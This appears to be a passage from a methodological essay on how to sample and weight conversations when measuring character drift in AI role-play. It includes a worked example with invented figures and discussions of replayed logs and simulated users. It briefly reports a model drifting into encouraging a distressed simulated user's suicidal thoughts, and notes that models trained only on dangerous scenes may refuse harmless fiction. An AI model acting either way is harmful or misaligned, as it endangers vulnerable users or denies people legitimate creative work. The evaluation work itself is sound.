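A cap on conversations per user keeps one person from filling a stratum. Without a cap, a sample from WildChat could include the same *Doki Doki* scene many times. With a cap of three, someone with 300 role-plays contributes three. But for the sample to match real traffic, each of those three must count 100 times as much as a conversation from someone who had only one. This weighting could let one person dominate the result again, so the researchers should report the rate with and without it.

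### A worked example with 1,000 dialogues

Suppose a test samples 500 role-plays and 500 other dialogues. Suppose also that, in real use, 70% of role-plays last up to 10 turns, 25% last 11 to 50, and 5% run longer, while the shares for other dialogues are 96%, 3.5% and 0.5%. These shares and the drift counts in the table are invented.

| Stratum | Sampled | Drifted | Weight if role-play is 0.4% of use | Weight if role-play is 30% of use |
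|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, up to 10 turns | 150 | 6 | 0.019 | 1.4 |
| Role-play, 11–50 turns | 200 | 32 | 0.005 | 0.375 |
| Role-play, over 50 turns | 150 | 60 | 0.0013 | 0.1 |
| Other, up to 10 turns | 300 | 3 | 3.19 | 2.24 |
| Other, 11–50 turns | 100 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.245 |
| Other, over 50 turns | 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.035 |

For example, if role-play is 30% of all dialogues, role-plays of up to 10 turns, which are 70% of role-plays, make up 21% of all dialogues. They are 15% of the sample, so their weight is 21/15, or 1.4.

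Of the 1,000 dialogues, 127 drifted, a raw rate of 12.7%. The weighted rate is calculated by multiplying the number of drifted dialogues in each stratum by the stratum's weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,000. It is about 1.3% if role-play is 0.4% of use, and 3.5% if role-play is 30%. The model and dialogues are the same in both cases, but the weighted rate is nearly three times as high in the second.

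Role-play accounts for about 3% of the weighted drift in the first case and 75% in the second. A test for a general assistant could therefore leave out role-play and barely change the overall drift rate, but a test for a product with 30% role-play would miss most of the drift if it did the same. In both cases, 40% of role-plays over 50 turns drifted, which matters to the users who have them but isn't visible in the overall rate.

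The 1.3% estimate is also imprecise, because nearly three-quarters of it comes from three drifted dialogues among the 300 short, ordinary ones. If six had drifted by chance, the estimate would have been about 2.3%. A sample designed to study long role-play is good for comparing strata, but estimating the overall rate precisely would require many more short conversations.

### Frequency, exposure or harm

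Sampling by frequency gives each real conversation the same chance of selection, so the result shows how often conversations go wrong. OpenAI samples this way when it simulates the release of a new model. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes tests on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If 0.4% of those were games and role-play, the sample would contain about 5,200 such conversations, enough to study separately.

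An outside researcher who has room for only 1,000 dialogues and samples them by frequency would get just four with role-play. Sampling by frequency also gives a one-turn unit conversion the same weight as a companion chat that has lasted for months.

Sampling by exposure gives more weight to conversations that last longer or have more messages. If the three length bands in the worked example average 3, 20 and 100 turns, dialogues that drift at some point contain 4.4% of all turns when role-play is 0.4% of use, and about 15% when it is 30%. The resulting sample is closer to what heavy users experience, but a few of them can dominate it. This method also counts every turn of a long dialogue that drifts, even if the drift starts only near the end.

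Sampling by possible harm focuses on conversations where a failure would do the most damage. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, eventually encouraging suicidal thoughts. In interviews for *Beyond Her*, one user said they repeatedly started sexual conversations with a character and had to be careful not to escalate them. Another, who was new to the app, felt uncomfortable when a character behaved unexpectedly. Even if such cases are rare, a developer would want to find them before release.

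The objection is that researchers have to guess where the harm will be and may miss failures nobody expected. Readers could also easily mistake a figure like *RoleFUZZER*'s 62% for a general failure rate. If developers test only dangerous scenes, they may train models to refuse harmless fiction as well, which would spoil role-play for many more people.

The best compromise is to use possible harm and conversation length to decide how many dialogues to sample from each stratum, then report results weighted by frequency and by exposure. Researchers can change the weights later, but they can't estimate results for a stratum they never sampled. They should also set aside some dialogues for a random sample, to catch problems outside the strata they thought dangerous.

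### What replayed logs can't show

Public logs contain real user messages, but many come from conversations with old models. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not reveal the failures, or the failure rates, found in current traffic. To check, it had five recent models each write a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour with those in its own traffic. At Suh and Chang's role-play rate of 3%, a sample of that size would contain about 3,000 role-plays, enough to repeat the comparison on role-play alone.

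Replacing only the last reply is also a weak test of drift, because it shows how the new model continues the old model's performance rather than how its own would develop. Suppose an old model playing Ruiz apologised on turns 8, 12 and 15. A new model writing turn 16 receives a history in which she apologises often, so it may well copy the old model's mistake. If the old model had played her perfectly, the new one would have fifteen good examples to follow.

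If the new model writes every reply, the user's later messages may also not fit the conversation. On turn 9, for example, the user might ask Ruiz why she is suddenly so polite, when the new model's Ruiz was never polite. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoid this by asking questions that don't depend on earlier answers, but this makes the conversation less natural.

Privacy also limits what logs can contain. Months of conversation with a companion chatbot may reveal someone's health, family and workplace, even after software removes the names. Removing names can damage the test, because part of keeping up the relationship is remembering whose wedding the user is talking about. Donated logs may lack the most private chats, where drift could matter most.

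### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users can respond to what the new model writes, but they may not behave like people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares assistants trained with different simulated users. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from human messages did better than those trained with models prompted to act as users. Some of the largest differences were in creative writing and role-play, which suggests that prompted models are especially poor substitutes for people in those conversations.

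In the tests described here, simulated users also don't swipe for another reply or restart a scene. If 10% of a model's replies are out of character, about ten bad replies would stay in the history of a 100-turn simulated conversation, where they could encourage more. A real user could swipe them all away. A test should therefore record both every reply the model produces and the thread the user keeps.

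Real users can also abandon the worst chats early, which can make a model look stable in a log of long chats. Suppose 100 chats reach turn 20, and the character has drifted in 20 of them. If the users abandon 15 of those 20 and continue all the others, only 5 of the remaining 85 chats, about 6%, have a drifted character at turn 21. With simulated users who never leave, the figure would still be 20%, which can make the model look worse than real users would find it.

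A better simulated user would reply, swipe, edit, restart, leave and come back the next evening, each about as often as real users do. Companies that run companion apps could supply those frequencies as totals, without releasing any conversations.
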